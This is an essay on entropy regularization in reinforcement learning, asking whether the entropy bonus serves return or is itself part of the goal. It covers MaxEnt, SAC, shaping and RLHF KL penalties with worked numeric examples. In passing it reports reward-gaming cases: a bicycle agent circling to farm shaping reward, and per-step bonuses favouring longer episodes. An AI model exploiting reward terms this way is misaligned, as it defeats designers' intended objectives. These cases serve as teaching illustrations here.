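# Why entropy is added to reward in reinforcement learning, and whether the reasons make it a means or a goal

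## What entropy regularization adds to reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Entropy regularization is a common addition that also gives the agent credit for keeping its choices random. Researchers have offered many reasons for it, even though a robot that should walk forward has no obvious use for randomness. Some of these reasons treat randomness as a help during training that the finished agent could do without, while others come closer to making it something the agent ought to have. Sorting them requires knowing exactly what term is added to the reward.

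### Return and policy entropy

At each time step the agent observes a state s (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (a set of motor torques), receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, which may depend partly on chance. The policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of task rewards over one run of the task, called an episode. If runs have no natural end, a discount factor γ just below 1 keeps the sum finite by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

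Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. An agent that can see the full state doesn't need randomness for this, because it can always take the action with the highest Q. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) start from this fact in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. They note that stochastic policies are useful for exploration, but that most methods get them by heuristics such as adding noise to the actions. To make the optimal policy itself random, one has to change the objective.

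The quantity to add is policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choice is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain to take one action. Its maximum is log n, when all n actions are equally likely, which is 0.69 nats for two actions and 1.39 for four. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also writes entropy as the average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. Most code estimates it this way, by sampling an action and negating its log-probability.

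For continuous actions such as torques, an integral replaces the sum, and entropy can be negative. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses a task whose actions lie between −1 and 1, where the uniform policy has entropy log 2, about 0.7. A uniform policy over an interval shorter than 1 has negative entropy, and as the policy narrows to a single action, its entropy falls without limit.

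### The MaxEnt objective and its solution

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, MaxEnt for short, adds the entropy of the policy at every step to the reward at that step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

The temperature α sets how much each nat of entropy counts in the objective, measured in units of reward. Setting α = 0 recovers the ordinary objective. The value of α is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing α by ten.

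A task reward depends on the state and the action taken, but the entropy term depends on the policy, including the probabilities of actions the agent did not take. Two agents could therefore pass through the same states and take the same actions but receive different entropy bonuses.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form. The soft Q-function counts future entropy along with future reward, and it obeys a recursion that Haarnoja and colleagues call the soft Bellman equation:

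Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = α log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/α )

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

The first line sets the soft Q-value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It leaves out the entropy of the current step because the action there is already fixed. In the ordinary Bellman equation, the value of a state is the highest Q among its actions. Here a log-sum-exp replaces that maximum and approaches it as α goes to zero. The third line is the MaxEnt-optimal policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(soft Q/α).

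Why an exponential? Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short derivation for a one-step problem, and it carries over to each state of a longer one. Call the exponential policy π̂. For any policy π, a rearrangement of terms shows that

E[Q] + α H(π) = V − α KL(π‖π̂)

where the expectation is over π's actions and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. V does not depend on π. So the left side, which is the thing to maximize, is greatest when π equals π̂, and its value there is V.

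Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, and the episode ends after either one. At α = 1, the actions have weights e² and e¹, so the policy takes the better action with probability 0.731 and the worse one with probability 0.269.

| Temperature α | Probability of the action worth 2 | Probability of the action worth 1 | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
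| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1.525 | 0.692 | 8.444 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.731 | 0.582 | 2.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.000 | 0.0005 | 2.000 |

At α = 1, always taking the better action scores 2, since that policy has zero entropy. Tossing a fair coin scores 1.5 + 0.693 = 2.193, and the exponential policy scores highest, at 2.313. At α = 0.1, the coin toss scores only 1.57, and the exponential policy puts almost all its probability on the better action. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two values, so actions with values of 102 and 101 would get the same split.

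When several actions are equally good, the ordinary problem can have many optimal policies. With a positive temperature, the MaxEnt problem has exactly one, which gives tied actions equal probability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the theory, shows that with a finite number n of actions, this policy is also approximately optimal for ordinary return, because entropy can't exceed log n. The agent can lose at most α log n/(1 − γ) in discounted return. For two actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 6.9, in a task where a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100. This worst-case loss is not negligible, though a real policy may lose far less.

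With continuous actions, a fully deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, so the MaxEnt objective rules it out at any positive temperature.

### Two practices that share a name

"Entropy regularization" refers to two methods that researchers often conflate. The first uses entropy only when the algorithm updates the policy at the current state. The second also includes entropy in the value function, so the agent's estimate of an action's value includes entropy from later states. The MaxEnt objective requires the second method.

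The difference is easiest to see in a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of each action it tried in proportion to the reward that followed. A common version adds a term that pushes up the entropy of the policy in the agent's current state. Schulman and colleagues call this the "naive" form and point out that it does not correctly estimate the gradient of return plus entropy, because it leaves out the current action's effect on entropy at later steps. Their "proper" form includes the later entropy terms in the return. They suggest thinking of the penalty for departing from a default policy as mental effort, in which case the naive form leaves out the later effort to which a decision commits the agent.

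Yu and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the term in the policy update an *entropy cost* and the term in the value function an *entropy reward*. They add that an entropy reward can favour one action over another because of the state it leads to, while an entropy cost applies to the current state's policy as a whole and does not.

An agent is in a hallway that leads to two rooms. The left room has one exit and the right room has four. Taking any exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent that maximizes only reward has no reason to prefer either room. An agent with an entropy bonus for only the current step chooses each room with equal probability. With α = 1 and no discounting, the left room has a value of 1 for a MaxEnt agent and the right room has a value of 1 + log 4, about 2.39. The agent therefore goes right four times in five, and each of the five routes has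 a probability of one fifth. Haarnoja and colleagues make the general point that the full objective maximizes the entropy of whole trajectories, while greedy maximization at the current step does not.

Now suppose the single door on the left gives a reward of 2. The agent with a current-step bonus compares values of 2 and 1 and goes left with probability 0.731, as in the table. The MaxEnt agent compares 2 with 2.39 and goes right about 60% of the time, accepting a lower reward to reach the room where it will have more acceptable choices. But if three of the four doors on the right carried a large penalty, they would add almost nothing to the log-sum-exp, and the room would be worth barely more than its one good door.

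Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, contains both uses of entropy. It trains a critic, which estimates the soft Q-function, and an actor, which is the policy. *MIFLOW* (2026) writes the two training rules separately. Without the details that stabilize training, they are:

Critic target: r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

Actor loss, to minimize: α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)

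Removing the term with α from the critic target stops the agent from planning for future entropy, though the actor's loss still penalizes too much certainty at the current step. This small code change means the agent no longer optimizes the MaxEnt objective. Experiments comparing the two forms do not consistently favour either. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that the full form, with entropy in both the critic target and the actor's loss, did as well or possibly better. Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of control tasks and found that keeping only the actor's term usually does as well or better.

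A constant added to the reward at each step can also change behaviour. Schulman and colleagues mostly use a KL penalty against a reference policy. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the penalty equals an entropy bonus minus a constant, α log n, at every step. The constant would not affect which policy is best in a task that never ends. In their Atari runs with Q-learning, however, the bonus version did slightly better than the standard algorithm and the penalty version did worse. Compared with the penalty, the bonus adds α log n to the reward at each step, which favours longer episodes, and they suspected that this, rather than entropy, might explain the gain.

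### The benefits its proponents claim

Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) gave five reasons for wanting a stochastic policy in the first place:

- When several strategies look promising, the agent explores better because it keeps trying all of them until one proves best.
- A policy that has learned many ways to do a broad task is a good starting point for fine-tuning on a narrower one, a benefit they call compositionality.
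- An agent that can do its task in several ways has more options for recovery when the dynamics are uncertain or an adversary disturbs it.
- The framework serves imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from demonstrations.
- Training converges better and becomes easier to compute.

The paper tests the benefits for exploration and fine-tuning, and credits the other three to earlier work. Most of the benefits involve the same idea, that a MaxEnt agent tries to learn all the good ways to do a task, while an ordinary agent looks for the best one. Such a policy is multimodal, meaning that it gives high probability to several distinct ways of acting. The paper arrives at policies of this kind by treating control as probabilistic inference, which produces the entropy term.

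The list has since grown. In 2017 the same authors left combining separately trained policies to future work. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) then proposed adding soft Q-functions to get a policy for several tasks at once. In 2021, theoretical work by Eysenbach and Levine extended the robustness claim from uncertain dynamics to altered rewards. The standard justification has otherwise changed little. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cites exploration, a smoother optimization problem and robust strategies, and adds that entropy keeps the policy from collapsing too early onto one action and reduces the noise in gradient estimates.

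Better convergence is a benefit during training, so it could hold even if the finished agent were fully deterministic. Robustness, however, is a property of the finished policy, which may therefore have to stay random.

### Where a goal can sit

Asking whether entropy is part of a trained agent's "goal" invites confusion, because people use the word for at least three things. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief on how machine learning systems go wrong, distinguishes the ideal specification, which is what the designer wants; the design specification, which is what the training objective scores; and the revealed specification, which is what the resulting policy behaves as if it pursued. The design specification is typically a simplified proxy for the ideal one, and the policy's behaviour may match neither.

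Entropy can be in the training objective without being part of the designer's aim. Someone who trains a walking robot with SAC, for example, may care only about how fast it walks. A designer might also want varied behaviour for its own sake but train on an objective with no entropy in it. The objective may also shift during training. SAC usually adjusts α automatically to hold the policy's entropy near a chosen target, and Yu and colleagues describe how α typically falls from a large value to a small one in the process. By the end the objective is close to ordinary return, but they warn that the early distortion may have a lasting effect, because the policy may already have reached a point it cannot easily leave.

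It is harder to determine what objective the policy behaves as if it pursues. The glossary of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* calls this the "behavioral objective" and defines it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward behind an agent's behaviour, and it requires an assumption about how the two are related. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the usual assumptions: the agent is optimal; it is "Boltzmann-rational", taking actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their ordinary Q-values; or it is optimal for return plus entropy.

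In the hallway, an observer sees an agent go right, to the room with four doors, about 60% of the time. If the observer assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational at α = 1, they will infer that the right room gives about 0.39 more reward than the left and that entropy is not part of the agent's goal. If they assume it is a MaxEnt agent, they will infer that the left room gives 1 more reward and that the agent gives up reward to have more options. Both accounts fit the behaviour perfectly, so the observer would have to change the building and retrain the agent to tell them apart. If the right room had a fifth door with the same reward as the other four, the MaxEnt agent would go right about 65% of the time, while the Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour would not change.

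## The case that entropy is only a means

The benefits that researchers claim for entropy are benefits to something other than entropy. This suggests an argument that it has no place in the agent's goal:

1. If people defend a term in an objective only by what it brings about, their defence gives no reason to want that term for itself.
2. The five standard defences of entropy name only effects on return, either on the task at hand or on a later one.
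3. So the five defences give no reason to count entropy as part of the goal.

"Goal" here means the designer's aim. The MaxEnt objective contains entropy, but a designer may have put it there only for its results.

The second premise needs checking against each defence. Better exploration matters because it leads training to a policy with a higher return. Robustness means that return holds up when the rewards or the dynamics change. The usual defence of keeping several solutions is also about return, since an agent can recover from a disturbance by switching to another solution when one fails. Someone could still resist the premise here, because they might simply like a robot to behave in varied ways. Combining soft Q-functions gives a policy for a new task without training from scratch, and a better starting point for fine-tuning shortens the training a new task needs.

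A means can be temporary or standing. A temporary means helps during training, and the designer can remove it from the finished policy without losing the benefit. A standing means has to stay in the finished policy, but only because it serves return or another aim. Randomizing in rock-paper-scissors is a standing means, because a player who only wants to win will become predictable and start to lose if they stop. A final end is something the designer wants even when it brings no other benefit.

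### The reasons its users gave

The technique is older than deep learning. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used reinforcement learning to search for the optima of fixed mathematical functions. One of their variants of REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, included an "entropy maximization strategy" and did especially well on problems with a more hierarchical structure. The purpose of such a search is to find the best point, and its randomness has no use after the search ends.

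In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues adopted the idea for A3C, an algorithm that trains a neural network on the experience of many agents running in parallel. They state that the agent's goal is to maximize expected return. Later they add the policy's entropy, with an adjustable weight, to what the algorithm maximizes, and report that this "improved exploration by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". They object to these policies because they are suboptimal, and a deterministic policy with the highest possible return would fully meet their stated goal.

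A3C uses entropy only in the policy update. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats entropy as a helper term in methods like A3C but as part of the main objective in SAC. The argument that entropy is only a means therefore has to cover more than A3C.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent's goal as expected return and shows how entropy might serve as a means to it. The paper studies policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the Q-function of the current policy and making the policy greedier, meaning more inclined to take the action with the highest Q. That action is hard to find when actions are continuous, and even with a short list of actions, being fully greedy about poor estimates can make the agent worse. Chan, Silva and colleagues therefore move the policy towards a softer target, with probabilities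 proportional to exp(Q/α). This target has the same exponential form as the solution to the MaxEnt problem, but they use it to reach higher return. In simple continuous-action tasks, one way of measuring distance to the target produced more exploration but left the policy further from optimal, which they count as a drawback.

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly describes a trade in which entropy improves convergence but introduces an "error", the return that the regularized policy gives up. Calling this an error makes sense only if return is the standard. The paper proves that the error shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/α), where Δ depends on the problem. In the choice between actions worth 2 and 1, the MaxEnt policy loses 0.269 in expected reward at α = 1, about 0.00005 at α = 0.1, and about two billionths at α = 0.05.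 A designer who cares only about return can therefore make the final loss tiny by lowering the temperature far enough.

### What researchers do with entropy once training ends

In some of the best-known work, researchers neither keep entropy in the finished agent nor count it when they compare agents. We would expect them to do both if entropy were part of what they wanted.

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, call the objective with zero entropy weight the "true objective". In a small gridworld, they started with a positive weight and let it decay, which helped training avoid a poor solution. In their simulated robot tasks, they scored each policy with its noise switched off and say this noiseless policy is the one they are interested in. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022)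 gives the usual rationale for changing the temperature over time, which is that the agent should need less exploration as training goes on.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced SAC, recommends making the final policy deterministic "for best performance". SAC's policy is usually a bell-shaped distribution over actions, so the experimenters used the mean action instead of sampling. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the mean action generally earned a higher return than sampling did. All the training curves in the paper show the sum of rewards without entropy, which the paper notes is different from what SAC maximizes.

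Entropy was useful during learning. On a difficult simulated humanoid, five SAC runs gave consistent results, while five runs of a deterministic variant with fixed exploration noise and no entropy term varied widely. Randomness that an agent uses while it learns and drops afterwards fits the definition of a temporary means well.

Taking the mean action does not remove all of entropy's effects, however. During training the critic learned to value states in which the agent would later have many acceptable actions, and the policy still reflects those values. In the earlier hallway example, one door on the left is worth 2 and four doors on the right are worth 1 each. At α = 1 the MaxEnt agent goes right about 60% of the time and earns 1.4 on average. If its designer makes it always take its most probable action, it goes right every time and earns 1. Its random choices had sometimes sent it to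 the better door, so removing the randomness without correcting the values lowers its return. *Soft Actor-Critic* acknowledges that, in general, the mean action need not be the best action for return.

The scoring convention is also weaker evidence than it looks. Algorithms with different temperatures, or none, need a common scale, and a researcher who values randomness could still report return for that reason. SAC's inventors sometimes describe it as if it had two aims. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) says the agent tries "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". But the paper also changes the mathematical problem so that entropy is no longer part of the quantity to maximize.

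### Return subject to a minimum entropy

The motive for the change was practical. A good temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which varies between tasks and also changes during training as the policy improves. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses the same formulation, presents it as a way to reduce the work of tuning. Instead of choosing α, the designer chooses a minimum entropy H̄ and solves

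maximize E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H̄ at every step t

The minimum applies to entropy averaged over the states the agent visits, so the policy can stay random where the best action is unclear and mostly take the best action where one is plainly better.

The temperature reappears when one solves this problem. Start with the last step, T, where only the immediate reward matters, and define

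L(π, α) = E[r] + α ( H(π) − H̄ ), with α ≥ 0

where H(π) is the average entropy. Suppose that for each policy someone picks the α that makes L as small as possible. If the policy has too little entropy, the bracket is negative, and a large α pushes L down without limit. If the policy has enough, the smallest value of L is just E[r]. So the policy with the best worst case is the one that earns the most reward among those that meet the minimum.

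Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and entropy is concave. As long as some policy exceeds the minimum, this allows one to swap the order, choosing α first and the policy second, and get the same answer. (Mathematicians call this strong duality.) Once α is fixed, αH̄ is a constant and drops out of the choice of policy. What is left to maximize is

E[r] + α H(π)

This is the MaxEnt objective for a single step. Its solution is the exponential policy whose temperature, α, is the multiplier on the constraint.

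The right α minimizes L. At the best policy for a given α, the slope of L with respect to α is H(π) − H̄, so minimizing L means raising α when entropy is below the minimum H̄ and lowering it when entropy is above. At the solution, either entropy equals H̄ or α is zero. Haarnoja and colleagues expect entropy to equal H̄ in most cases, because the policy with the highest return is deterministic when the agent can see the full state.

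They then work backwards. At step T − 1, future value is the reward at step T plus α times the entropy at that step, which is what a soft Q-function counts. The same reasoning gives a multiplier for step T − 1. In theory every step has its own α, but the working algorithm uses a single α and alternates small updates to it with small updates to the networks. The guarantee for this kind of alternation assumes convexity, which neural networks lack, but the method worked in their experiments.

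In the choice between rewards of 2 and 1, requiring at least 0.3 nats of entropy gives the better action a probability of 0.911. The expected reward is 1.911 and the multiplier α is 0.43. If both rewards are ten times larger, the policy stays the same and α becomes 4.3. This multiplier is the rate at which expected reward falls as the minimum rises, so in the original problem, raising the minimum by 0.01 nats would lower expected reward by about 0.0043. In the ordinary MaxEnt objective the designer sets α directly, whereas with a constraint the designer sets the minimum entropy and α follows from the task.

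SAC with automatic temperature therefore ends up about as random as its entropy target, rather than as random as possible. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) explains that the usual rule lowers the temperature α when the policy is more random than the target, which allows entropy to fall.

The constraint does not by itself show that entropy is a means, even though return is now the only thing the agent maximizes. A constraint takes priority over the objective, so the agent may not let entropy fall below the minimum for any amount of extra return. Someone who valued randomness for its own sake could write down the same problem. The better evidence is that Haarnoja and colleagues scored SAC by its mean action, which makes the policy deterministic. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy has an entropy of minus infinity, which is below any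 minimum one could set, so they dropped in evaluation the constraint they had enforced during training.

### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Entropy differs from reward shaping, another kind of added reward, which is clearly a means. Shaping gives the agent extra reward to guide it towards a distant goal, but if done carelessly, it changes what the agent learns to do. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a simulated bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

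Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules this out. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the extra reward for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then a policy is optimal with the extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. Over a whole run, the terms cancel because the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the extra reward changes every policy's value by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, any other change to the rewards except rescaling them may make a worse policy optimal.

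In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, each move has a reward of −1. If every move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and a move back give a total reward of 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating that loop forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, each step back subtracts 3, and the same loop gives a total of −2.

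In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that giving a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to its initial Q-values instead. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically, so this type of shaping amounts to a better first guess at the Q-values.

An entropy bonus has no such guarantee. It depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to actions, and an agent that returns to its starting state keeps the bonuses it collected on the way. Even in a one-step problem with two actions, the bonus makes it optimal to sometimes take the worse action, although always taking the better one would earn more reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that potential-based shaping also leaves the MaxEnt-optimal policy unchanged.

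*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the common bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states are not potential-based either and can also change the optimal policy. But those bonuses typically fade as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings, whereas the weight on entropy stays constant at a fixed temperature. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds that a bonus given at every step can favour longer episodes in tasks that end, and Yu and colleagues found that SAC failed in this way.

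A bonus can be corrected so that it doesn't change which policies are optimal. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts other added rewards into a potential-based form, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the intuition as waiting until the last step of the episode and then subtracting all the bonus given so far. If this were done with entropy, without discounting, the total bonus would be zero for every policy, and the objective would be return again. A designer who wanted entropy only to help training could accept this correction if entropy still helped, but one who wanted entropy for itself could not, because the objective would no longer reward it overall.

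Entropy can still be only a means even though the bonus changes which policy is best. Engineers often accept a method that biases the answer slightly if it finds the answer much faster, and they can shrink the bias at the end. But anyone who uses entropy purely as a means needs to account for that bias.

### Whether something useful can also be an end

One reply is that a useful thing can also be valuable in itself. Health helps people work and travel, but most people would want it even if it didn't. Entropy could likewise both improve exploration and be worth having for its own sake.

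The reply is correct, so the argument shows only that the five defences fail to support entropy as a final end. It does not refute the idea. Supporting it would require a reason to prefer more entropy even when all the effects are equal. Suppose two policies earn the same return on the present task, on every later task and under every change of rewards or dynamics, but one is more random. The five defences give a designer no reason to prefer the more random policy. The MaxEnt objective scores it higher, but only because the objective includes entropy, and the designer would still need a separate reason to adopt that objective.

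A harder objection is that the same argument makes return a means too. Designers rarely want return for itself. They might reward a robot for forward speed, for example, because they want it to do useful work. Someone who holds the means view can reply that "final end" here means final relative to the task as the designer has posed it. The task reward roughly describes what the designer wants done, while the five defences justify entropy by its effect on that reward.

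### Three tests for each benefit

Since the general argument can't rule out that entropy is an end, each claimed benefit needs its own examination.

The removal test is to drop entropy from the finished policy and see whether the benefit survives. If it does, entropy was a temporary means; otherwise it is at least a standing means, and the test can't establish whether it is anything more. The result can depend on how entropy is removed. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its mean action runs straight into the obstacle, so the most probable action is the fairer comparison in that case. Switching off the noise also leaves entropy's influence on the Q-values in place, as the hallway example shows. Lowering the temperature to zero and continuing to train gives the agent a chance to correct the Q-values too.

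The substitution test is whether another technique would serve as well. In the A3C paper, Mnih and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents without an entropy bonus. These agents explored by taking a random action with some small probability, and giving the parallel agents different probabilities generally improved performance. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) cites work suggesting that a careful choice of the initial policy already supplies useful exploration, and concludes that the usefulness of an entropy bonus depends on that choice and on the task. If a substitute works, entropy is one tool among several. Even if every substitute fails, being indispensable doesn't make entropy an end. It also matters what the substitute replaces, because taking random actions at a fixed rate replaces the bonus but keeps the randomness.

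The conflict test is to see which gives way when entropy and return conflict. *Soft Actor-Critic* gives a small example. With rewards scaled down, the policy became nearly uniform, and the paper calls the result a substantial degradation of performance, even though the MaxEnt objective favours near-uniform behaviour when rewards are that small. With rewards scaled up, the policy became nearly deterministic too early and got stuck in poor solutions. The paper faults both too much and too little entropy because both reduce return. This isn't conclusive, since someone who wanted both return and entropy would also object to an agent that ignored its task. Stronger evidence that entropy is a final end would be a designer who keeps some entropy despite knowing that it reduces return and brings no other benefit.

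Even that would miss a person who values entropy only as a tie-breaker between policies with equal return, because such a person never has to give up any return for it. We also can't tell what a designer wanted from the fact that an agent breaks ties this way, since the randomness can be a by-product of the algorithm. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* proves that the idealized, continuous-time form of one family of policy-gradient methods converges to the optimal policy with the greatest generalized entropy, even with no entropy in the reward.

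## The case that entropy is part of the goal

The five standard defences of entropy are all based on its effects. Three other lines of work lead to an entropy term, or a close relative of one, without relying on its effects. Control as inference derives the MaxEnt objective from probability theory. Some researchers who fine-tune language models want a model whose outputs match a whole distribution, which a model that always gives the single best output can't do. Under the maximum occupancy principle, varied behaviour is the agent's only goal, and rewards are the means of sustaining it.

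### Entropy from probabilistic inference

Control as inference treats choosing actions as inferring what the agent probably did, given that it did well. Levine (2018) gives a full derivation in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He credits the same framework and objective to several earlier researchers, including Toussaint in 2009 and Ziebart in his 2010 thesis.

The model attaches a yes-or-no variable O to each time step, where O = 1 means that the step was "optimal". Levine sets its probability to

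p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

A probability can't exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or below. In episodes of fixed length, one can subtract the highest possible reward from every reward without changing the problem.

Suppose first that every action has a certain outcome, and that the model gives all feasible trajectories (sequences of states and actions) equal weight before it considers rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a trajectory τ, given that every step was optimal:

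p(τ) = exp( R(τ) ) / Z

R(τ) is the return of the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all feasible trajectories. The hallway has five trajectories, one to the door worth 2 on the left and four to the doors worth 1 each on the right. The left one has a weight of e², or 7.39, and the four on the right have a weight of e each, or 10.87 together. The right side therefore has a probability of 10.87/18.26, which is the 60% found earlier for the MaxEnt agent.

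The next step is to find a policy that produces trajectories with these probabilities. A policy π generates τ with probability q(τ), the product of π(a|s) over the steps. Levine measures the mismatch by the KL divergence from q to p:

KL(q‖p) = E[ log q(τ) − log p(τ) ]

where the expectation is over trajectories that the policy generates. The logarithm of q is the sum of log π(a|s) over the steps, and the logarithm of p is the sum of the rewards minus log Z. Substituting both and reversing the sign gives

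−KL(q‖p) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] − log Z

The average of −log π is the policy entropy, and log Z doesn't depend on the policy. So the policy that best matches the target maximizes return plus entropy, at a temperature of 1. Dividing the rewards by α at the start gives a temperature of α instead.

The entropy term comes out of the derivation without being added as a bonus, and the derivation includes no claims about exploration or robustness. Someone who sees acting well as a kind of inference could say that entropy belongs in the objective as much as reward does, and that ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where the temperature goes to zero.

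But the derivation can produce a bad policy when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe payment of 5 or a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise costs 10. The gamble is worth −8 on average, but exact inference values it at log(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9e⁻¹⁰), about 7.7, and the resulting policy gambles 94% of the time. This happens because inference assumes that everything went well, in which case the gamble probably paid off, and treats this luck as if the agent could bring it about.

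Levine calls the result risk-seeking and warns that such policies can have disastrous outcomes. He fixes this by holding the chance events at their true probabilities and letting only the policy vary. The terms for chance then cancel, and the objective is again return plus entropy. He shows that this is a recognized form of approximate inference called structured variational inference. The fix is sensible, but it weakens the claim that entropy follows from the mathematics alone, because Levine rejected the answer that exact inference gave based on how the agent would behave.

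Other choices in the derivation matter as much. Levine grants that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first. If an action's weight were proportional to its reward instead, the agent choosing between rewards of 2 and 1 would take the better action two thirds of the time, and the matching objective would be the expected logarithm of reward plus entropy. The variable O does not independently justify the exponential, because, as Levine points out, one can drop O and assign the weights exp(r) directly, as Ziebart did, and get an equivalent model.

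One can also keep the model and its exponential weights and get a problem without entropy. When each action has a certain outcome, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return, so finding it is ordinary planning. Entropy enters only when one looks for a policy that reproduces the whole distribution of trajectories and measures the match by this particular divergence.

I think the derivation proves that maximizing return plus entropy is equivalent to matching a distribution over trajectories weighted by exp(return). This specifies exactly what a MaxEnt agent optimizes, but it gives a reason to want entropy only to someone who already wants to match that distribution. When Levine explains why the framework is valuable, he mostly lists benefits, such as a natural exploration strategy and access to approximate inference algorithms.

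### Matching a distribution instead of finding the best output

Some designers want a distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue that treating such a model as an agent searching for the best action misdescribes what its developers want.

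Their subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer. They then adjust the language model to earn a high reward r(x) for its texts x, with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀:

J(π) = E[ r(x) ] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The weight β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure. The best policy is

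π*(x) = π₀(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the exponential is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. By the same algebra as Levine's derivation, J equals −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant. Maximizing reward with a penalty for leaving the prior is therefore the same as minimizing the KL divergence of π from the posterior.

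The penalty is a relative of the entropy bonus:

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + E[ log π₀(x) ]

The first term favours spread, and the second favours texts that were likely under the prior. A uniform prior makes the second term a constant. With any other prior, the penalty measures entropy relative to that prior. Suppose a model can give three replies, and α and β are both 1:

| Reply | Prior probability | Reward | Reward alone | With entropy bonus | With KL penalty |
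|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.739 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.201 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 0.665 | 0.061 |

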